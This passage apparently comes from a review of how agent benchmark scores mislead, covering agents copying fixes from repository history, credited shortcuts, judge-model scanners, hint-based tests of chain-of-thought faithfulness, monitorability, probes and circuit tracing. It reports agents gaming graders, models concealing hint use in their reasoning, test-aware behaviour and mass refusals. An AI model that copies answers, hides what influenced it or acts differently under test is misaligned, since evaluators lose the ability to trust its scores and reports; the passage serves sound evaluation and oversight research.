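The copying agent also has a close counterpart in real traces. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working on a bug in Django, a widely used web framework. It searched the repository's history, found the later fix and reproduced it exactly, including the programmer's explanatory comment. The matching comment suggests copying because two programmers may well write the same short fix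 but are unlikely to explain it in identical words.

Evaluators sometimes inflate scores accidentally. One scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used for τ-Bench leaked benchmark data to the agent. They discovered the leak only by reading the traces, after paying for the runs, and had to throw out that scaffold's results.

Scores can also be too low for mundane reasons. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own evaluations. Mohl and colleagues report that one model refused about 30% of its tasks and used the tool meant for submitting answers to do so. A harness records such refusals as failures, although they don't show whether the model could have done the tasks. In a safety evaluation, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because a model that refuses to carry out a cyberattack in a test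 may still be capable of one.

An agent's instructions and software setup can also limit its performance. One web benchmark included an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 withheld answers even when it had found the right information, because it was not sure the information was enough. In another case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, researchers raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

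Such cases show that wrong scores happen but not how often. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The researchers checked whether the agent had really failed in 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two judge models from different companies reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed.

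Of the 150 runs scored as failures, 23 (15.3%) were wrongly counted against the agent. In 16 of these, the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was impossible or the test environment was broken. One task, for example, was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Another five runs lacked enough evidence for a verdict. The share of failures wrongly counted against the agent ranged from none of 24 on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, to five of 23 on WebArena and the same on AssistantBench.

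If the same rates held for the booking agent's 76 failures, about eight would be good repairs that the tests rejected and about four would be impossible tasks. Correcting for both would raise its score from 62% to about 67%. But Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit could raise scores but not lower them. An audit of successes might have lowered them again.

The audit also shows why agents fail, which a score cannot. In the 122 genuine failures, agents planned badly or failed to check results or notice feedback much more often than they clicked on the wrong thing. A developer who had looked only at the success rate might have spent months improving click accuracy.

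### Did the shortcut earn the score?

An agent with a shortcut available may not take it. Mohl and colleagues made correct solutions available to agents to create examples for their study, but the agents often did the task honestly anyway and sometimes failed with their own solutions. An agent that does take a shortcut may also gain nothing from it. An analyst who treats every exposed answer or suspicious action as cheating will therefore overstate the problem.

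*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-part test to distinguish these cases and a tool, HackDetect, to apply it. The analyst asks whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. A judge model proposes the answers and must cite the exact place in the trace, the submitted work or the grading record that supports each one. The software then checks that the cited places exist.

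The copying agent had a shortcut available because the benchmark's makers left the later versions in the repository. It used the shortcut by pasting in the repair, and the grader recorded a 1. The diagnosing agent had the same shortcut available but never used it. A third agent might use the shortcut and get no credit, because the repair it copies fails the hidden tests. Credit can also go to the wrong work when an agent hasn't attempted a shortcut, as when one benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission.

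Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut by the gap

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure G for the copying agent, a tester would delete the later versions and run the agent again. If it now fails, G is 1 on that task. If it diagnoses the fault for itself and passes, G is 0, and the original pass was a fair guide to its ability after all, even though it had copied.

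Five cases had the necessary comparison, with G ranging from 0.447 to 1.00. In one, the task was to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others, but the benchmark always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639 with it and 0.018 without it, so G was 0.621. The empty submission had the largest G, because its score fell from full marks to zero when the grader checked it properly.

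The smallest gap, from Frontier Science, is less certain. Frontier Science is a set of science problems whose solutions appear in published papers. Runs whose answers closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues describe this as a comparison on the same tasks, but runs were not randomly assigned to find the paper, so those that found it may also have been better in other ways. Because a shortcut was already known in all five cases, they show how large the inflation can be but can't establish its usual size.

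HackDetect found a credited shortcut or an invalid score in 331 of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science (67.0%) and 24 of 36 on AutoLab (66.7%), which sets research and optimisation problems. In the other groups of traces combined, it found 76 in 1,855 (about 4%), and five groups had none. Even the 4% is not an estimate for agent benchmarks in general, because for five benchmarks Shao and colleagues audited only runs that already looked suspicious. The figures do support the conclusion that the frequency of shortcuts depends heavily on the benchmark's design. On Frontier Science, two models from different companies had similar rates, 65.0% and 69.7%.

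HackDetect's labels agreed fairly well with human labels on 53 Frontier Science traces. It wrongly flagged two of the 12 runs that had worked out the answer. It found 29 of the 38 that copied from the source paper, so it probably misses some copying.

Its labels also depend on a judgement about what each benchmark is for. One AutoLab task asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent wrote down the best known design, which is public, and got full marks. Shao and colleagues count this as a misleading score because the benchmark was meant to reward discovery, though an engineer who only needed the network would have counted it as a success.

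### How well automated readers find faults

HackDetect looks for one kind of problem, while Mohl and colleagues tested whether judge models could find four kinds in traces from several benchmarks: access to the correct answer, broken tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about the form of the answer. They wrote a prompt, which they call a scanner, for each kind and ran it with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then compared the flags with people's ratings of traces that had not been used to develop the scanners.

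The results varied widely. The table gives sensitivity and F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. F1 is 1 for a perfect scanner and falls towards 0 if either measure is poor.

| Fault | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | GPT-5.4: F1 | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing by guessing | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Access to the answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
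| Unclear answer format | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.4 had a low F1 on tool failures because it raised many false alarms. It found 74% of the failures, but only 16% of its flags were right. Many of the wrong flags came from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers and leaves software uninstalled on purpose because installing it is part of the task. GPT-5.4 mistook the missing software for tool failures. On a customer service benchmark, it also treated ordinary remarks by the simulated customer as leaked answers.

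These figures are rough. The people who labelled the test traces found only ten with tool failures, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity runs from 0.42 to 1.00. They could also see the scanners' output while labelling, which may have biased their ratings towards it and made the scanners look better than they are. But Mohl and colleagues did little to tune the scanners, and consider the results a reasonable lower bound on what such tools can do.

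Even so, the scanners found faults that random reading would probably have missed. In some CORE-Bench tasks, the agent could read the answer from the code that draws a graph, without running the analysis. Another task required the colour of a line and counted "light blue" as wrong because the answer key had "blue".

Scanners this uneven raise the question of how many traces someone has to read before a clean result means anything. Suppose that at least 5% of a benchmark's traces contain a certain fault, and that a reader notices it 80% of the time. The chance of finding the fault in any one trace is then at least 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the chance of finding nothing in n traces is at most 0.96^n. To be 95% confident that the fault is rarer than 5%, the reader needs this chance to fall to 0.05:

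0.96^n = 0.05, so n = log 0.05 / log 0.96 ≈ 73.4

That means 74 clean traces, close to the 75 that Mohl and colleagues recommend for human readers. The same calculation gives about 120 for a scanner that notices half the faults, and about 350 for one with Sonnet 4.6's measured sensitivity to tool failures, 0.17.

Ruling out rarer faults takes far more reading. To rule out a fault rate of 1%, a reader who catches 80% of faulty traces would need to read about 375 traces and find no faults. This calculation assumes that people check every flag and discard the false alarms, and that the traces are independent. Five runs of the same task are not independent, because a fault in the task is likely to show up in all five or none. The result applies only to the agent that produced the traces, since a different agent may find a shortcut that this one missed.

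Measuring how well the scanner works is harder still. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measure of its sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed faults. If one trace in ten contains a fault, people would have to read about 1,000 traces to find that many.

### What a process score adds to outcome and cost

Judge models can also rate the quality of an agent's work instead of looking for a particular fault. Evaluators already know whether the agent passed the visible check and how much the run cost, so *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether adding a rating of the trace improves predictions based on those two facts.

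Yan and colleagues had agents write a test that exposes a known fault in a piece of software. The visible check was whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code. But a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the fault, so they also checked whether it passed after the real repair, passed again on a second run, and still failed after an unrelated change. Neither the agent nor the judge model saw these extra checks. Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that ran and failed, but only 208 of those tests passed the hidden checks. The other 514 were bad tests that the visible check missed and a judge could have caught.

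Five judge models from the open Qwen3 family rated every trace on questions such as whether the agent had reproduced the fault and whether its test was specific to that fault. Yan and colleagues then predicted which tests would meet the hidden standard, always for software the prediction method had not seen. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen test that met the standard above a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

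Outcome and cost alone gave an AUC of 0.826. Adding the largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, raised this by 0.050 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.081) to 0.876. The four smaller judges added at most 0.023, and none of their gains was clearly different from zero. The largest judge's ratings were useful for the 722 tests that had passed the visible check. Of those it rated above the median, 42.0% met the hidden standard, compared with 17.2% of the rest.

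Yan and colleagues then gave the prediction method eight simple counts from each trace, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test. With these counts included, the largest judge added only 0.020, and the stricter of the two intervals for this gain includes zero. They conclude that simple counts recover most of what the judge contributes.

The reported figures make it doubtful that the counts contain the judge's information. If they did, adding them to outcome and cost should have improved the prediction nearly as much as adding the judge did, but AUC rose only from 0.826 to 0.827. The judge's contribution shrank when the counts were included because the prediction that used everything was worse (0.847) than the one without the counts (0.876). The counts may have made the method overfit its training data. They are easy to record, but this experiment is weak evidence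 that they can replace a judge.

A judge's rating can also depend on what the judge is shown. When Yan and colleagues told the largest judge whether the test had passed the visible check, the AUC of its rating alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831. A judge given the outcome can repeat it as a rating, which an evaluator could mistake for insight into the process. Hiding the agent's tool outputs made no clear difference to that judge, so its rating may have rested largely on the agent's own account of its work, which may not be truthful.

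The study covers a single type of task, and 91% of the good tests came from two software projects. All the agents were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the judge helped most with the smallest of them. Larger judges might help more. Traces could still be useful for finding shortcuts even though the average gain was modest. The copying agent's trace would completely change an evaluator's judgment of one pass, but such traces would barely change the average if only a few runs in a thousand involved copying.

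### Cost, unreliable judges and better benchmarks

Kirgis and colleagues argue that analyzing a trace costs less than running the agent again, because a judge model reads each trace only a few times, whereas an agent reprocesses its growing record at every step. They are answering the objection that trace analysis costs too much and that an evaluator with a fixed budget should buy more runs instead. Analysis is cheap for runs like those on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which averaged about 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It costs much more for the newest evaluations, which can use 100 million to a billion tokens on one task, according to Mohl and colleagues.

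Whether money is better spent on reading traces or on extra runs depends on the question. A handful of traces will reveal a fault that affects half the tasks, as in τ-Bench. Extra runs would not have explained that fault, however many there were, but they are the only way to expose the diagnosing agent's inconsistency.

Another objection is that an evaluator who cannot trust an agent's score without reading its trace has no more reason to trust a judge model that reads the trace, or a second judge that checks the first. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a poor agent can still be a good reader. GPT-5's success with the τ-Bench faults fits this argument, but Sonnet 4.6's failure to notice most tool failures does not. Evaluators therefore need to test each judge on each kind of fault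 before relying on it.

A sample of traces labelled by people ends the regress. People also misread traces, as the two τ-Bench teams' disagreement on nine tasks shows. But evaluators can count and discuss such disagreements, and if they publish the traces, others can check the labels.

A third view is that all this effort should go into building better benchmarks. If the makers of the booking benchmark had removed the later versions, nobody would need to look for copying. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer and agents more capable. Much of the trace evidence does point to repairs that designers can make, such as correcting the answer key, hiding the solution and checking that a submission is not empty. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, the agents, the harness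 or the scoring changes, because a stronger agent can find a shortcut that earlier agents never tried.

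## What a model's stated reasoning and internal activity can show

The trace reveals the agent's copying because the harness records actions such as opening a file. A model that remembers the maintainers' repair from its training data can write the same code without opening anything, so its trace may look much like that of an unusually quick engineer. Detecting this kind of shortcut requires more direct evidence of how the model produced the code.

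Two sources seem to show how a model reached its answers. Most recent language models write out some reasoning before they answer, and a reader can look there for signs that the model calculated the answer, remembered it or used a leaked answer key. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also record its internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word.

### Planting a hint

Stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is good evidence of process only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer. Nobody has the true account to compare it with, so researchers create a case where they know part of the truth. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model chooses B the first time and D when the hint favours D, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful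 reasoning should acknowledge it. The researchers discard the cases where the answer did not move to the hinted option and calculate

faithfulness rate = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint moves 30 answers out of 100, and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%.

The idea goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put biasing features into the prompt, such as a pattern in where the right answers appeared in the worked examples. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, these features systematically changed the models' answers but never appeared in their explanations. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simplest account, in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

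In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before answering. They used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and GPQA, a science benchmark. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the same study as finding disclosure in "well under 20% of cases", so the figure depends on which cases are averaged. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for answers they could get by exploiting a hint, the models learned to use the hints, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

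Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. One hint, which moved the target answer to position A, changed too few answers to be useful. The other five produced 10,276 switches, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge model, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), with no clear relation to size. They also varied by hint:

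| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag marks this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The last three rows are the most relevant to inflated benchmark scores because they resemble a real leak. Even in those rows, the reasoning left out the hint in roughly a quarter of cases.

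### How far to trust the rates

The rates depend heavily on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other judge models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The models' rankings also differ between the two methods, although Young writes that they stay stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh of the 12 models under Claude Sonnet 4 and first under the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's main figure is 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% from Chen and colleagues. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since 2025, and that his judge applied a broader definition.

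A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance. In the example of 30 switches, suppose that 6 would have happened if the researchers had asked again without the hint. The hint then caused only 24 of the switches, and the model had nothing to acknowledge in the other 6. If its reasoning mentioned the hint in 12 of the 24, the rate is 50% instead of 40%. Chen and colleagues adjusted for chance switches. Young counted every switch to the hinted answer, though he used a setting intended to make the models' outputs repeatable, which should have kept chance switches rare.

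A more basic objection is that a hint can influence an answer through the model's reasoning without being mentioned there. Suppose a hint favours D, and the model then writes three true sentences that support D, overlooks a fact that supports B, and chooses D. The text doesn't show where the preference came from, but the model may still have reached D through those sentences. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested for this with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. They found that hints could change answers through the reasoning text even when the text never mentioned them. They tested only three models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a similar pattern, in which hidden information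 influences individual choices within reasoning that still sounds plausible.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude only that the absence of hint words does not prove that reasoning is unfaithful. This is a fair correction to the hint experiment, but it does not help an evaluator much, because a reader who sees a plausible argument for answer D and no mention of the answer key that prompted it will still overestimate the model's ability.

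The experiments also differ from a real leak in that they mostly use wrong hints, whereas a leaked benchmark answer is usually right. Wrong hints make it easy to attribute a changed answer to the hint, but they probably make the results too optimistic about how often models disclose that they used a hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Part of that gap may arise because a model given a correct hint can also solve the puzzle itself, and then has less reason to mention the hint. But if the gap holds more widely, stated reasoning is least informative when a leaked answer is correct, which is when the leak inflates the score.

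An evaluator also needs to see the reasoning itself, because the final answer can omit information that the reasoning contains. When Young searched for words connected with the hints, they appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they know. A simpler explanation is that a short final answer usually justifies the chosen option without describing how the model reached it. A keyword search cannot distinguish between these explanations.

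### When the answer depends on the text

People can add 7 and 5 in their heads, and anything they write about it afterwards plays no part in the sum. Few people can multiply 4,657 by 3,286 without paper, so the written lines are part of the calculation. Similarly, a standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it may have to write down intermediate results to complete a long calculation. Emmons and colleagues (2025) call written reasoning "rationalisation" when it plays no part in reaching the answer and "computation" when the answer depends on it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) uses the same idea. It treats the text as a scratchpad that models use for memory and planning, and examines whether it contains enough information for monitoring in practice.

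In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested this on 11 models from six families, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5. A simple hint stated the letter of a wrong answer. A complex hint made the model work out the letter, for example by saying that the answer is (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is C. Dhoot gave each model 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly without help. He then compared how often the model silently chose the hinted option with how often it chose that option without a hint.

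Every model silently followed simple hints more often than this baseline, by margins ranging from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest margin was 5 points, and models that followed these hints wrote out the decoding. Dhoot acknowledges that the models may have been unable or unwilling to decode the complex hints. The result therefore does not show that a model inclined to hide its use of a complex hint would fail to do so.

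A task may require written reasoning from one model but not from another. Dhoot measured how much each model needed to write as the drop in its accuracy when it had to decode a hint immediately instead of writing first. Most models needed to write to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Even so, no model silently followed this wider set of encoded hints in more than 30% of runs, including hints it could decode without writing. Models seem to write out their reasoning partly out of habit, and Dhoot warns that training against a monitor could remove the habit.

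Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the same issue by planting a mistake in the reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step (for example, a 2 to a 7), deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model then gives a wrong answer, it probably relied on the altered step. Gemma-2-9B, a small model, gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it depended more on its written reasoning where the questions were harder for it.

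The trend might have arisen because the kinds of mistake differed between these benchmarks, so Jia and Mu also planted matching kinds in different tasks. They found that difficulty mattered more than the kind of mistake. Numerical mistakes led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time in the multistep arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times as often as in GSM8K. Mistakes in words, such as a reversed conclusion, led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time in GSM8K.

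Jia and Mu go too far when they infer from a model's recovery that its written reasoning did not determine the answer. A model that reads "3 + 4 = 9" and then writes "so with 7 apples left" has ignored one line, but it may still need the lines that follow. The wrong answers on the hardest benchmark are also somewhat ambiguous. Two human readers checked one group of cases that an automatic rule had marked as following the planted mistake, and judged that the model had ignored the mistake in 40% of them. The trend ran in the same direction after this check, but 40.9% is probably too high an estimate of how often the mistake itself caused the wrong answer.

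*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reviews other work and reports that a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning when problems need more computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. It also reports that larger models without that training tend not to use the reasoning they write. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

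So stated reasoning deserves more trust on a hard mathematics benchmark than on a quiz of familiar facts. Memorisation is an exception, because a model that remembers the answer to a hard question doesn't need written reasoning to reach it and can write a derivation to fit.

Stated reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability, or how well a reader can detect problems from what a model writes while working, was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

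### What a probe can read

Santos-Grueiro argues that if a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, the results cannot establish how the model will behave elsewhere, so evaluators may need evidence from inside the model. Evaluators face much the same problem when they try to distinguish calculation from recall.

A language model consists of layers, and each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers, called activations, vary with the input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from them. To build one, researchers run the model on many examples, save the activations from a chosen layer, label each example, and fit the classifier to predict the label. They then test it on new examples.

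Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, used probes to test whether a small network's activations contained the right answer to questions it still got wrong. The network was learning to follow chains of relations, like "the neighbour of Anna's teacher". With 40 possible answers, guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. The probes succeeded 5.6% of the time when the questions were in English-like sentences, and 10.2% when they used abstract symbols.

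A probe can do better than guessing without finding anything that the network has learned, so Lam-Muir compared these figures with two controls. He fitted the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the network, which gave 2.5% on the sentences and 4.6% on the symbols. He also calculated that a rule exploiting how common each answer is could score 4.8% on the sentences and 4.6% on the symbols. On the sentences, the original probe beat the stronger control by less than a percentage point. The result was statistically significant, but it falls far short of showing that the network already had the answer.

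Even a much more accurate probe would show only what information a model's activations contain, and the model may not use all of it. To find out whether it uses a particular piece of information, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the relevant activations, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

Jia and Mu fitted a probe to Gemma's internal activations to predict whether the model would ignore a planted mistake, correct it or follow it. The probe was right 99.9% of the time, but they had assigned the labels with a keyword rule that partly reflected which kind of mistake they had planted, so the probe could score well by recognising the kind of mistake. With better labels from a judge model, accuracy on the same activations fell to 75.0%.

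The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found. Across 11,556 generated texts, this failed to switch the model from one behaviour to another. Using eight directions changed the model's behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the mistake. The failure does not prove that the model ignores the information the probe detected, since the intervention may have been too crude, but it leaves the claim that this information causes the behaviour unsupported.

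### An addition that the model describes wrongly

A circuit is a more ambitious kind of explanation, which identifies the parts of a network that carry out a computation and shows how each one influences the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They replaced some of its components with features that each respond to something a person can recognise, such as "a number ending in 6". They could then see which features activated others leading to a particular output.

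In one example, the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But its internal activity showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another, running in parallel, determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Later features combined the two results.

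The two paths together determine the sum, though neither does alone. Suppose the rough path places the sum between 88 and 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the answer must be 95, and the model never has to carry a 1. Researchers could test this account by replacing the activity for "6 plus 9" with the activity for "6 plus 8" and leaving the rough path alone. If the account is right, the model should answer 94.

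The model scores 1 on this sum with either method, but the two methods support different predictions about longer sums. Carrying works for numbers of any length, whereas combining a rough estimate with a last digit may not be precise enough for long numbers. A reader who believed the model's explanation that it carried would be more likely to expect it to add long numbers correctly. The model gave that explanation after it had answered, when someone asked for it. If it had written the carrying steps first and used them to reach the answer, they could have been part of the computation.

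### Two algorithms for the same sums

The model in the addition example used a method that its users might not expect. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed in a controlled setting that networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. The paper's small networks learned to add whole numbers from 0 to 58, with the count returning to 0 after 58, much as hours go round a clock. For example, 50 + 20 gives 11 instead of 70.

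Networks of both kinds placed the numbers around circles. In the algorithm that the researchers call the Clock, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, and the total gives the angle of the answer. In the Pizza algorithm, it finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers and uses the direction of that midpoint from the centre. If the numbers are a and b, and w is 2π/59, the midpoint is

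cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second bracket gives a direction whose angle is half that of the answer, so doubling it gives the angle for a + b. Ignoring its sign, the part before that bracket is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 50 and 52 the distance is about 0.99, so the direction is clear. For 50 and 20, which lie almost opposite each other, it is only 0.03, so the direction is hard to determine. The network handles this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

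Both algorithms can get every sum right, so an accuracy score would not distinguish them. But they produce different patterns in the network's output scores, which show how strongly it favours each possible answer. In the Pizza algorithm, the scores depend on the distance between a and b, and Zhong and colleagues used this as one way to tell the algorithms apart. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran several versions in parallel.

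This evidence is unusually strong because the task has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and the researchers knew the mathematics well enough to specify exactly what each algorithm should do. It proves that equal scores can come from different algorithms in trained networks, which the earlier comparison of two sorting procedures only illustrated. It does not show how often this happens in large language models, whose tasks have no complete list of questions and no agreed set of possible algorithms.

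### Explanations that need their own evidence

Researchers cannot yet do for a large model what Zhong and colleagues did for their small ones. The readable substitute in a circuit study never reproduces the original components exactly. For each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues add the difference back as an error term so that the final output matches, but nobody can interpret that term, and it may contain part of the real computation. Their method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on. It can therefore show what information moved from an earlier word to a later one, but not why the model drew on the earlier word.

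Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on a judgement about what counts as satisfying, and they chose many of the examples in their paper because the method had worked on them. Jia and Mu describe circuit tracing as more conclusive than studies of outward behaviour, but labour-intensive and limited to individual examples.

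A tidy diagram of a circuit can also be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the research's risks and proposes a common framework for evaluating such claims. Interventions are the most convincing check because their results can contradict the explanation. But an intervention that changes the model's answer from 95 to 94 supports the explanation only for that sum, and the model may add 3,628 and 5,977 differently.

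### From one answer to a whole score

Suppose a coding agent passes 124 of the 200 tasks in the booking benchmark, a score of 62%. An evaluator reads its reasoning for those passes and finds ten in which the model writes that it remembers the maintainers' repair. If models acknowledge such memories 75% of the time, about 13 passes came from memory, and the score without them would be about 56%. If models acknowledge them 25% of the time, about 40 passes came from memory, and the score would be about 42%. Hint experiments have found rates in a range that includes both.

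Reasoning that doesn't mention memory is even harder to interpret. If five passes came from memory and the model had a 25% chance of acknowledging each, the chance that its reasoning would mention none of them is 0.75^5, or about 24%. At the 2% rate that Chen and colleagues found after training on exploitable hints, it is about 90%. It is also doubtful whether any of these rates applies to memory, because a hint is in the prompt, whereas a model may have no way of telling that a repair it produces is one it saw in training.

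Circuit tracing might show how a model produced one short answer, but explaining a whole benchmark score this way would be hard. Even if the method worked for a quarter of the 200 tasks, those 50 would not be a random sample, since it probably works best where the computation is simplest. Researchers would also have to trace many steps per task. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and agents' runs are far longer.

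Probes take little enough compute to run on every task. An evaluator could show a model the repairs for some practice tasks, train a probe to distinguish those runs from runs without the repairs, and apply it to all 124 passes. This would give an estimate of copying across the whole benchmark, which a circuit or a few admissions by the model cannot provide. But the probe might have learned to recognise the practice set-up instead of the copying, much as Jia and Mu's probe learned which kind of mistake they had planted. To find out, the evaluator would have to test the probe on copied and uncopied runs from other software projects, with repairs that reached the model by a different route.

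## Removing or replacing one part at a time

An evaluator who suspects copying can also test for it directly by deleting the later versions from the booking library's history and rerunning the benchmark, as in Shao and colleagues' measure of a shortcut. An ablation is a rerun with one part removed or replaced. Because the evaluator chooses what to change, a difference in scores is better evidence of cause than a comparison between runs that happened to differ.

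### Running the comparison

The evaluator keeps the tasks, the grader, the model version and the budget the same in both conditions. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, adds four more controls: the software that serves the model, the amount of text the model can take in at once, the time limit and the random seeds. The serving software can change scores considerably. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned errors or cut answers short, and the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-Bench between two ways of connecting to its own model.

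Suppose the booking agent passes 124 of the 200 tasks with the history and 100 without it. When the history is removed, the agent fails 30 tasks it had passed and passes 6 it had failed, while the other 164 results stay the same. If the history made no difference, each of the 36 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

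Agents also pass and fail different tasks from one run to the next when nothing has changed, so the evaluator should re-run the original set-up as well. A small benchmark can miss a real effect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) estimates that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

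### Choosing what to change

Removing a tool shows how much the score depends on that tool when the rest of the set-up is in place. Closing internet access tests whether the agent can do the task without looking anything up. Hiding part of the input tests whether the system uses that information. Swapping the scaffold, the software around the model, tests whether the score holds with a different one.

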